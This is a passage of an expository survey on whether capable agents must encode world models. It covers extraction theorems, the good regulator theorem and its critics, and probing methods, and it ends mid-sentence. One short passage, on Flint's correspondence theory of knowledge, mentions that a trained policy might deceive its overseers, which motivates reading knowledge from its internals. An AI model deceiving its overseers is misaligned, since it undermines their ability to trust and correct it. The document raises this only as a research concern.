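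Unlike Richens and colleagues, Letcher and colleagues experimented on agents without a built-in model. In variants of a maze called FourRooms, they recovered the transition function almost perfectly from 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to just four positions. The model extracted from this agent had a normalised squared error of 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside that model came close to the best possible score on new goals, including reaching a target velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

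Across networks of different sizes, models extracted from higher-scoring agents were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. This fits the theorems, which link the extracted model's accuracy to the agent's quality.

Two of the measurements should be interpreted with caution. The Reacher agent's Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, thousands of times larger than that of the model extracted from them. The general theory does not explain why such inaccurate Q-values yield such an accurate model. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the researchers trained one agent on positions and another on velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents with very different goals may encode similar models, but the models' shared error may also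 come from the decoder that produced both.

The method is narrower than the choice-based theorems in some respects. It needs access to the Q-values and the reward function, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy. The theory doesn't cover hidden states, and the researchers haven't tested the method on very large environments. For environments that are both continuous and unpredictable, the proofs hold only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

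### What a single reward reveals

Harwood and colleagues measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent has only one goal. They assume that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. An observer starts out considering every possible transition function equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal for some reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that this gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

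The proof shows that every policy is optimal in an equally large share of environments. Suppose two policies for the vacuum cleaner differ only in the hall, where the first goes right and the second goes left. Each flat in which the first policy is optimal has a twin in which the effects of right and left in the hall are swapped. The second policy moves through the twin as the first moves through the original, so it must be optimal there. The swap pairs up the two sets of flats without changing their volume, so the sets are equally large. The same argument works for any two policies, whichever states they differ in.

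Environments in which two policies do equally well make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so ties don't affect the argument. Almost any small change to the transition probabilities of such an environment will make one of the policies better. The space therefore divides into mⁿ equal parts, one for each policy. Learning the policy identifies which part the environment is in, which provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

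The reward hardly matters, as long as it depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. The result is the same whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or total reward over a fixed period of more than one step. The assumption about the observer's starting beliefs matters more, although the result also holds for any beliefs unchanged by relabelling the actions. Whatever the starting beliefs, the average information can't exceed n log₂ m bits, because there are only mⁿ possible policies.

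For 9 states and 4 actions, the policy provides 18 bits. The environment has 36 state-action pairs, each with 9 probabilities that must add up to 1, so specifying it takes 288 real numbers. The policy provides 1/16 of a bit per number.

In the 3-by-3 grid, the arrows determined nine of the twelve boundaries because the decoder's builders knew that every move leads to a neighbouring cell or nowhere, which left only 431 possible layouts. That constraint is absent here, where a move from cell 1 might lead to any cell with any probability.

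The calculation also shows why recovering a full transition function requires policies for many goals. By a rough count, specifying all 288 numbers to the nearest hundredth takes 1,360 bits. At 18 bits per policy, that would require optimal policies for at least 76 different rewards, and more if the policies carried overlapping information.

### Many goals or many environments

The results so far concern an agent in a single environment, although Harwood and colleagues consider a whole space of environments in order to count. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, by contrast, concerns an agent that copes with many altered versions of its environment. The recovered model is *causal*, meaning it specifies which variables influence which others.

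A causal model can contain more than a transition function. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's state includes whether a window is open and whether the floor beneath it is wet, because rain blows in through the window. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, so it captures how often an open window and a wet floor occur together, but not which causes the other. In an undisturbed flat, the robot can plan for any goal without knowing this. But if someone spills a bucket of water, the robot needs to know that wetting the floor doesn't open the window in order to adapt. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

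| Result | What the agent must do | Environments the agent must handle | What the decoder reads | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Perform well on many goals | One | First actions | Transition function, with bounded error |
| Cifuentes | The same, with random choices or hidden states allowed | One | Probabilities of first actions | Transition function, with a larger error |
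| Letcher and colleagues | Estimate values for one or more goals | One | Q-values, policy and rewards | Transition function, exact if the Q-values are exact and the goals suffice |
| Harwood and colleagues | Be optimal for one reward | One | The policy | n log₂ m bits about the transition function |
| Richens and Everitt | Perform well after many changes to the environment | Many | Decisions | Causal model |

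The reconstruction test also involves several environments, but only the decoder has to work for all of them. The procedure of Richens and colleagues can therefore pass the test with a separate agent for each flat, even if every agent would fail in all the others.

To infer an environment from an agent's policy, researchers have to observe the agent pursuing several known goals. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar requirement. There, researchers know the transition function and try to infer the agent's reward from its policy, but they have to observe the agent in several environments because a single one generally leaves the reward ambiguous.

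### From behaviour to internals

All these methods except P-learning use only the system's behaviour, whereas the reconstruction test is about its internals. But a network computes its behaviour from its internals. If a flat's transition function can be worked out from an agent's choices, and the agent learned about that flat in training, the information must be somewhere in its weights. A decoder can recover the transition function by running the network on many goals and collecting its choices, so such agents should pass the weights reading of the test.

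The case for activations is weaker. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations over all goals taken together, but the activations at a single moment may encode much less. When the robot has to choose between at most 10 crossings and more than 10, its activations need only determine which is more likely, and a rough indication that crossings succeed more than one time in ten would be enough. The experimenter gets the figure of 0.3 only by comparing the robot's choices for different values of k.

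The theorem's procedure can also fail to recover information that a system has. An agent might hold an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices violate the regret bound. The procedure might then fail where examining the agent's activations would succeed. Richens and colleagues offer a version that recovers the agent's own model, even if that model is wrong about the environment. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts in line with it, so it can't help establish that one exists.

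Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model, for instance to plan, or settle what the agent knows about its environment. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model takes. A robot that switches tasks at k = 30 may have stored the probability 0.3 and worked out each answer from it, or it may have stored a hundred separate answers. The experimenter would extract the same transition function in either case.

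## The good regulator theorem and the dispute over the word "model"

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than the extraction theorems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what they took to be a proof of it. They concluded that engineers no longer had a choice about building models, and that the brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

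Researchers still cite the theorem this way. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) reads it as showing that anything capable of adaptive control "must have, or embody, a model" of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem bears on machine consciousness but grants that regulation requires an internal model. The proof supports a much weaker conclusion, and each later attempt to improve on it has had to change what "model" means.

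### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, given by a fixed function Z = ψ(R, S). Each state occurs with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and chooses an action, possibly at random, so a conditional distribution P(R | S) describes its behaviour completely.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

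H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is *optimal* if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z). They chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner meets three kinds of floor equally often and has three brush settings:

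| Floor | Off | Gentle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | dusty | clean | clean |
| Rug | dusty | clean | jammed |
| Carpet | dusty | dusty | clean |

Suppose also that it always cleans the tiles and the carpet, but on the rug it uses the gentle setting 70 per cent of the time and leaves the brush off otherwise. Overall, the floor ends up clean with probability 0.9 and dusty with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, and if the robot always used the gentle setting on the rug, the entropy would fall to zero. The same argument applies to any regulator that can produce different outcomes from the same state, so an optimal regulator must always produce the same outcome from a given state.

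An optimal regulator may still vary its actions in a given state. On tiles, the gentle and strong settings both leave the floor clean, so the robot could toss a coin between them without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. The "every" in the title is therefore too strong, as Conant and Ashby half concede when they remark that some optimal regulators are not models but that these are all needlessly complex.

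Conant and Ashby use the word "model" only as a name for this function. Before settling on that usage, they considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and an underground map that preserves only the connections between stations. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and admitted that one could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition.

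Conant and Ashby's own definition of a model is easy to meet. A robot that uses the gentle setting on both tiles and rug is one of the simplest optimal regulators, although its brush setting doesn't show which of the two it is on. A robot that never switches its brush on also qualifies. It leaves every floor dusty, so the entropy is zero, because entropy measures how steady an outcome is, whether or not anyone wants it. The robot's action is still a function of the floor, since a constant is a function. Conant and Ashby assume for simplicity that all optimal regulators produce the same spread of outcomes, which is false here, but they say the assumption makes no essential difference.

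Even when the action tracks the state, the regulator may not be doing anything that deserves to be called modelling, because the proof assumes the regulator receives the state itself as input. Suppose a floor sensor puts out 0, 1 or 2 volts and the brush motor needs exactly that voltage. A plain wire between them is then an optimal regulator, and its "model" of the floor is a copy of its input.

This definition of a model requires less than the reconstruction test does. The robot with its brush off gives a decoder no information, and the wire gives it nothing beyond the current observation. The definition is stricter only about noise. A robot that chooses at random between equally good actions isn't a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it could still pass the reconstruction test.

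Conant and Ashby let the regulator see the state directly because they concentrate on regulation that responds to the cause of an error, which can in principle be perfect. Regulation that responds to the error itself always leaves some variation in the outcome. For example, when a cow's blood cools, its muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the temperature has dropped. The cow's skin can also sense a cold wind and start the heating before the blood cools. An ordinary thermostat responds to errors in room temperature, the outcome it controls, so it fits poorly into a proof where the action depends on the state alone and the outcome comes afterwards. *From Maps to Metabolism* nevertheless uses a thermostat as its example of a regulator that contains a model. Li and colleagues consider the theorem inspiring but of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises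 are unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Behaving as if one had identified the state

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's original paper might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. His main objection is that a regulator can reconstruct nothing and still behave exactly like one that reconstructs the system's state.

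He gives the regulator an input X, such as a camera picture, in place of the state, so that it has a real task of reconstructing the state. Suppose each picture determines the kind of floor. An optimal regulator without needless variation will choose the same brush setting for every picture of the rug. It behaves like a machine that identifies the floor, discards the picture, and chooses a setting for that floor. But it might just look up the setting in a list of ten thousand pictures, and have no internal state that corresponds to "rug".

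The argument extends to pictures that leave some doubt about the floor. The *posterior* is the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed, for instance 80 per cent rug and 20 per cent carpet. For this case Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. If two pictures give the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action for both. Its action is therefore a function of the posterior. Again, the regulator need not have calculated the posterior to behave this way.

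Entropy is harder to handle because it depends on the overall mix of outcomes, so the best action for one picture may depend on what the regulator does after seeing the others. Wentworth didn't know whether his result held for entropy. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, later proved a version for entropy-minimising regulators with imperfect knowledge.

### When memory must match the posterior

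Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In his revised setup, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives Y, which determines the game it is playing, meaning how its action and the state affect the outcome. By then X is no longer available, so the regulator must choose its action using only M and Y.

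Suppose the robot vacuum sees a clue in the morning about whether the bedroom door will be open that evening. In the evening, it can either try the bedroom or clean the kitchen. Trying the bedroom earns 1 point if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, while cleaning the kitchen always earns c points. The owner announces c only in the evening. The robot should try the bedroom if the chance that the door is open is greater than c.

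| Morning clue | Chance of an open door | Best choice if c = 0.5 | Best choice if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom window open | 0.9 | bedroom | bedroom |
| Laundry basket out | 0.9 | bedroom | bedroom |
| Nothing unusual | 0.6 | bedroom | kitchen |
| Suitcase in the hall | 0.2 | kitchen | kitchen |

If c is always 0.5, the robot needs to store only one bit, "bedroom" or "kitchen", which is a decision rather than an estimate. If c may also be 0.75, it needs three labels. The first two clues, the window and the laundry basket, can share a label because they lead to the same choice whatever the owner announces. The last two clues each need their own label because they require different plans from the first two and from each other. The robot's labels then match the posteriors one to one.

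The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations give the same posterior, the same plan is optimal for both in every game, so a memory that distinguished them would waste storage. If they give different posteriors, Wentworth assumes that at least one game requires different actions, so a regulator that stored the two observations identically would play that game badly after at least one of them. So M is the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same. Wentworth also assumes there is only one optimal policy, but says this just makes the proof shorter.

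Wentworth's version of the theorem depends mainly on the variety of games. For every pair of different posteriors, some possible game must require different actions. When the state is just whether a door is open, bets at every value of c between 0 and 1 are enough, because some c lies between any two different probabilities. A more complicated state needs a richer set of games. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator needs to model only what affects the outcomes being regulated, so the success of model-free learning doesn't contradict these theorems. Wentworth replied that he fully agreed about the original theorem and partly agreed about his own version, in which the condition on the games ensures that every difference between posteriors affects some outcome.

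The result depends on the other assumptions too. If the robot knew in the morning what the evening's game would be, it could decide at once and store only its decision. The same would happen if Y revealed the answer, for example by including a picture of the door, but Wentworth's calculation excludes this by treating Y as independent of the state. A penalty on storage prevents the robot from keeping everything it saw. Without it, the memory would still have to distinguish different posteriors, but it could also contain a complete photograph of the hall. A robot that could accept small losses might store probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61 under the same label.

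Trained networks are rarely optimal, and ordinary training doesn't reduce their memory to the minimum. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes neither optimality nor minimal memory, and considers how well an agent does on average when it bets on what it will observe. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, and the better bet after each wins with probability 0.75. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must choose between the bets with the same probabilities each time, so on average it wins half the time, one third less often than the best policy. Any agent that wins more than half the time on average must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

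This result puts no upper limit on what the memory contains. It also allows the agent to ignore any distinction that the bets don't test, as Nayebi points out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly draws conclusions about an agent's memory from its behaviour. Unlike the agents in extraction from goal-conditioned policies, its agent receives no task description and has only its own history, so whatever it knows about the environment has to be in its memory.

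Wentworth's notion of a model requires more content than the reconstruction test, since the memory must determine the whole posterior. But it is weaker in another way, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the memory encodes the posterior. The robot could use the numbers 7, 2 and 5 as its three labels, and a decoder built from examples of 7 and 2 would have no way to interpret 5. Researchers could work out what 5 means by setting the robot different games and watching its choices, but they would then be decoding the rest of the robot along with its memory. A system with an arbitrary code could therefore meet Wentworth's standard even if no decoder could interpret the code from the memory alone.

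### Golf balls, bicycles and rocks

Control theorists developed a stricter relative of the 1970 theorem called the internal model principle. In a recent version by W. M. Wonham, a controller has to cancel disturbances from its environment. Under certain assumptions, a perfect controller must have a different state for each state of the environment, and its next state must depend only on its present one while regulation is perfect. The first condition rules out a controller that stays in a constant state while its environment changes.

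Imran Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both definitions of a model are too permissive. His counterexample to Conant and Ashby is a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is one of the simplest optimal regulators, so by their definition it counts as a model of the hole's location. He also questions whether removing randomness makes a regulator simpler, since a noise-free device may be harder to build.

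He argues against the internal model principle with the example of a bicycle riding over rough ground that gradually levels out. Each height of the ground compresses the front suspension spring to a different length, so the lengths mirror the heights. Once the ground is level, neither the height nor the length changes. The spring meets both conditions, but it doesn't use its length to predict anything, and nobody could use it to simulate the ground ahead. All its information about the ground comes from the ground itself, moment by moment.

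One could respond by requiring that the environment stop influencing the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani's next example also meets this requirement. Waves arrive at a beach at regular intervals, alternately high and low. A high wave at time 0 throws a rock far up the beach, while a low one drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays there, and radioactive decay inside it serves as a clock.

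We can sort the rock's possible states into two groups. The first contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and the second contains the remaining combinations. The rock is in the first group exactly when the wave is high, so its grouped states match the waves forever, although no wave touches it again. But whoever sorted the states already had to know the pattern of the waves. Thobani adds that nobody could store a complete list of which states belong to which group, because the clock has infinitely many states. A person could use the rock to predict the waves only if the states in each group had something else in common.

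He concludes that mappings between two systems are easy to find. In his view, a model must also have variables that an agent can use to predict the target system and so succeed at a task. The agent may be the controller itself or a person. He also considers requiring that a model be able to run without input from its target, but he thinks complete independence may be too much to ask. He offers this as an initial suggestion and leaves it to others to prove when an agent needs such a model.

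The reconstruction test gives the intuitive verdict on these examples if researchers choose the family of environments well. Suppose the waves alternate on some beaches and follow a pattern of two high and one low on others. Two rocks that met the same first wave will be in identical states, so no decoder can tell which kind of beach either is on. If all the beaches had alternating waves and differed only in the first one, a decoder could succeed, but it would get only one bit from the rock, because its builders would have supplied the alternating pattern. The spring carries information about the current height of any terrain, so it fails the test only if the decoder has to do better with the spring's state than it could with the current observation alone, which here is the force on the wheel.

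The internal model principle's notion of a model is therefore weaker than the reconstruction test, because it allows a separate mapping for each environment. Thobani's notion is stronger than the test in one respect, because it requires that the agent can use the information, and a system could pass the test with information it never uses. But Thobani's notion doesn't require several environments, so a robot that plans with a map of the only flat it will ever see counts as having a model under it.

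### Being a model and having one

Conant and Ashby wrote that a regulator must *be* a model, meaning that it mirrors the system it controls. Many people who cite them mean that it must *have* a model, in the sense that its internal states stand for beliefs about the system. Something can have a model without being one. For example, a detective's notebook may contain accurate beliefs about a burglar without behaving like the burglar.

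*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about having a model. The theorem is meant to account for the many simulated creatures and simple robots in artificial life research that perform tasks with no apparent model. An observer specifies a *good set*, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

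For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The heater raises the temperature by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree when it is off. After each change, a sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and "medium" at 20. Cold switches the heater on, warm switches it off, and medium leaves it as it was. The thermostat then cycles through four combinations:

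| Heater now | Temperature now | Temperature next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

An observer can now assign a belief to each state of the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with it. "On" stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

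These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reported "medium", she would conclude it was 20. The thermostat stays in its "on" state, which stands for the belief "19 or 20". This belief is less precise than hers but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as it doesn't rule out a possibility that such reasoning leaves open. They prove that the beliefs update consistently in this sense if and only if the system never leaves the collection. Because the collection lies inside the good set, the agent can also be said to believe at every step that its goal is satisfied.

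The theorem covers every good regulator within its framework of deterministic systems and discrete time steps. It doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment or have the simplest possible design. But the beliefs depend on the observer's choices about where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which collection to use. Virgo and colleagues stress that these choices aren't arbitrary, since the system's dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent. They still regard the model as belonging to the observer as much as to the system.

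Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must assign it a single belief that never changes, roughly that the world is somewhere in the collection. A detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how closely an agent's internal states are intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this. Because trivial models count, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

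Their notion of having a model is weaker than the reconstruction test, because the observer uses the true environment to work out what the agent believes. Suppose the rat that keeps its right side to the wall starves if it goes too long without eating, food keeps reappearing in cell 9, and the good set contains every situation in which the rat is alive. Its route always leads back to the food, so if it can survive long enough between meals, it is a good regulator in all 431 layouts. The theorem then allows an observer to interpret the rat as having an accurate model of each layout, although it stores no map. The observer gets each map by looking at the maze, which a decoder can't do when it is tested on a held-out layout.

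## Whether the decoder does the work

A decoder that never sees the maze could still produce a map that the rat itself doesn't have. The reconstruction test requires only that *some* process recover a rough picture of the environment from the system's internals, and critics object that such a process exists for almost anything that has interacted with an environment.

The objection has three premises. An environment changes whatever interacts with it, and different environments change it in different ways. If every environment in a family leaves a different trace, some function maps each trace back to the environment that left it. The test doesn't limit how complicated this function can be. A rock that has lain in a flat for a year should therefore pass, so passing would tell us little about a robot.

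Traces of the environment E in a system's internals I are enough for a perfect decoder exactly when H(E | I) = 0, where H(E | I) is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, that remains once we know the internals. This means that no two environments ever produce the same internals. The condition doesn't depend on what the system does with its internals. Testing the decoder on held-out environments stops people from storing the answers in it, but they may still build in a general theory of how light marks stone.

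### A rock and a video camera

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asked what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system such as a shipping container. His practical worry is that a trained policy may learn more than its makers expect. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might build a model of the psychology of the people in its household. Because such a policy might deceive its overseers, he wants a definition of knowledge that they can apply to its internals without relying on its answers. Three of the definitions he tried and rejected concern how a region stores information.

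Under one definition, a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to resemble the whole, as a ship's chart does when the crew draws a coastline on it. This is too strict, because a map in a computer's memory doesn't look like a coast. A decoder that could only compare shapes would fail on nearly every neural network.

Flint's next candidate was *mutual information*,

I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E),

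where H(R) and H(E) are the uncertainties about the region and its environment taken separately, and H(R, E) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the region reduces uncertainty about the environment. It is the same however the region encodes the information, so a map in computer memory counts. But so does a rock orbiting the Earth. Light bouncing off the Earth alters the rock's surface at the subatomic scale, and the rock thereby gains, in Flint's estimate, an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs.

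The marks may carry less information than he suggests, because they also depend on the rock's earlier condition, its temperature and all the other radiation that hits it. Someone who doesn't know these things can infer much less from the marks. But the marks probably carry some information, and an unrestricted decoder can use it.

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried to exclude the rock by ignoring fine physical detail. A *digital abstraction layer* groups a system's physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory cell, for instance, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and the rest as "low", and the program's next step depends only on the label. Flint proposed counting only the mutual information between such groups and the environment. Stray marks on a rock don't form groups of this kind.

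Flint's counterexample to this proposal is a camera that saves every picture it takes. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a robot that builds a model from the same pictures and then deletes them. Flint would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, and much more concerned to find it deriving models of human psychology from that data. Yet deriving a model can never increase mutual information, because it adds no new observations.

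A recorder would also allow the wall-following rat to do well on the reconstruction test. Suppose the recorder saves each move as "ahead", "left" or "right", relative to the way the rat is facing. In layout B, where a wall separates cells 8 and 9, the rat reaches the food with this list in its memory:

ahead, ahead, left, left, right, right

Although the list doesn't include any cells or walls, a decoder given the rat's rule and starting position can use it to trace the rat's route through cells 1, 4, 7, 8, 5, 6 and 9. The rat goes left only when it can go neither right nor ahead. When it went left in cell 8 it was facing cell 9, so there must be a wall between them. In total, the decoder can work out whether there is a wall at seven of the twelve boundaries. Restricting the decoder to a snapshot of the internals doesn't prevent this, because a snapshot of the recorder contains the whole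 journey. The rat behaves exactly as it did without the recorder, and only the decoder keeps track of where the rat was.

### Mapping a computation onto a rock

Philosophers have discussed a more extreme version of the objection, in which the rock need not have interacted with anything relevant. Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) argues that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Putnam was arguing against the view that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) similarly claims that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. Searle concluded that computation is something observers attribute to physical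 objects.

Putnam's construction is easy to apply to the vacuum cleaner. Suppose that in five successive minutes it is in the kitchen, hall, kitchen, hall and bedroom. A rock on the windowsill passes through five slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₅, in the same five minutes, since it warms up and its atoms decay. We define "kitchen" as r₁ or r₃, "hall" as r₂ or r₄, and "bedroom" as r₅. Under these definitions the rock goes through the same sequence as the vacuum cleaner, and other definitions would match the rock to any other five-minute route.

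In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) replied that such a mapping must also hold under counterfactual conditions. If the robot had stayed in the hall for the third minute, the rock would still have been in state r₃, and the mapping would wrongly have given "kitchen". The reconstruction test imposes a similar condition by requiring one decoder to work in several environments. Defining "kitchen" as r₁ or r₃ required already knowing the robot's route, and the definition doesn't work for the next route.

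Chalmers also showed that counterfactuals alone don't solve the problem. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it starts in. We can then assign a dial position to each possible starting state of an automaton and write a separate list of definitions for each position. For automata that take no input, such a rock satisfies the counterfactual conditions too. Chalmers therefore added a condition on structure. The automaton's state must have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the rules prescribe. The rock with a dial works like the robots whose serial numbers select one of eight stored floor plans. A large family of environments rules out both, because walls can occur in combinations for which nobody has written a list.

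Requiring several environments is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, because Putnam's rock would have been in the same states whatever the robot did. Counterfactuals don't rescue mutual information in the same way. Flint's rock would bear different marks if people had acted differently, and mutual information already takes this into account, since it is defined over a range of possible environments. (Flint starts from only a closed physical system and a region inside it, which makes it hard to say what the alternatives are. Researchers who apply the reconstruction test don't face this difficulty, because they have to specify a family of environments.) To exclude Flint's rock and camera, researchers have to restrict the decoder.

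### Control tasks

The best-known restriction comes from research on probes, which are small decoders trained to predict some feature from a network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, start from the same worry as Flint. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned.

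They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they made up a *control task* with the same words and the same 45 labels. Each distinct word received one label at random, and kept it wherever it occurred. "Run" might always count as an adjective, for example. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

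selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at identifying parts of speech, but it memorised random labels almost perfectly, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help. However, simple probes may miss some information about grammar. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, flexible probes remained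 more accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity.

A probe's score on random labels also depends on the network it reads. By calculation from Hewitt and Liang's figures, the same kind of linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on random labels when it read an untrained network, 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer than from the second. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper therefore objects to the whole method, questioning its assumption that random labels reveal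 the ability of the probe alone.

Researchers also have to choose a control that tests for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, or copying an activation from one run of a language model into another, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control at every layer in the main analysis, so they were detecting more than position.

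For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio instead of a difference,

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task),

where the control is the same dataset with its target values shuffled. If a probe misplaced cities by 500 kilometres on average and a probe trained on shuffled positions missed by 2,000, the error reduction would be 0.75.

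Control tasks measure how well a decoder can memorise, but the reconstruction test already prevents memorising by using held-out environments. As Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can do better than chance on random labels only for words it was trained on. If we assigned a random floor plan to each flat, every decoder, however powerful, would do equally badly on new flats.

The decoder that reads the rat's recorder calculates the route rather than memorising anything, so it would do well on real layouts and no better than chance on shuffled ones. That would make it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes a property. For the recorder, it indicates only that the information is there, not how much computation is needed to extract it.

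### Description length and usable information

A different approach is to charge for the work of decoding. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that two people both have a network's activations, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In one version of the scheme, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on both blocks, and so on. With K possible labels and n₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

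L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, earlier blocks).

Suppose we want to record whether there is a wall between cells 5 and 6 in each of a thousand grids, and walls are as common as gaps there. Without compression, the answers take 1,000 bits. In one network, a single activation encodes the answer. The probe guesses at random for the first ten grids, then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer for each remaining grid. Each of those answers takes 0.0145 bits, so the total description length is 10 + 990 × 0.0145, or about 24 bits. In another network, the information is so hard to decode that the probe guesses at random for the first 500 grids before it does as well, and the total is about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the difference in description length shows how much more the second one had to learn.

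The result depends on how people obtain the decoder. A neural network might need thousands of examples to trace the rat's route from the recorder's list, which would make the code very long. A programmer who knows the rat's rule could write the same decoder in twenty lines.

Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They first fix a class V of permitted decoders. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(Y | X) that any decoder in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

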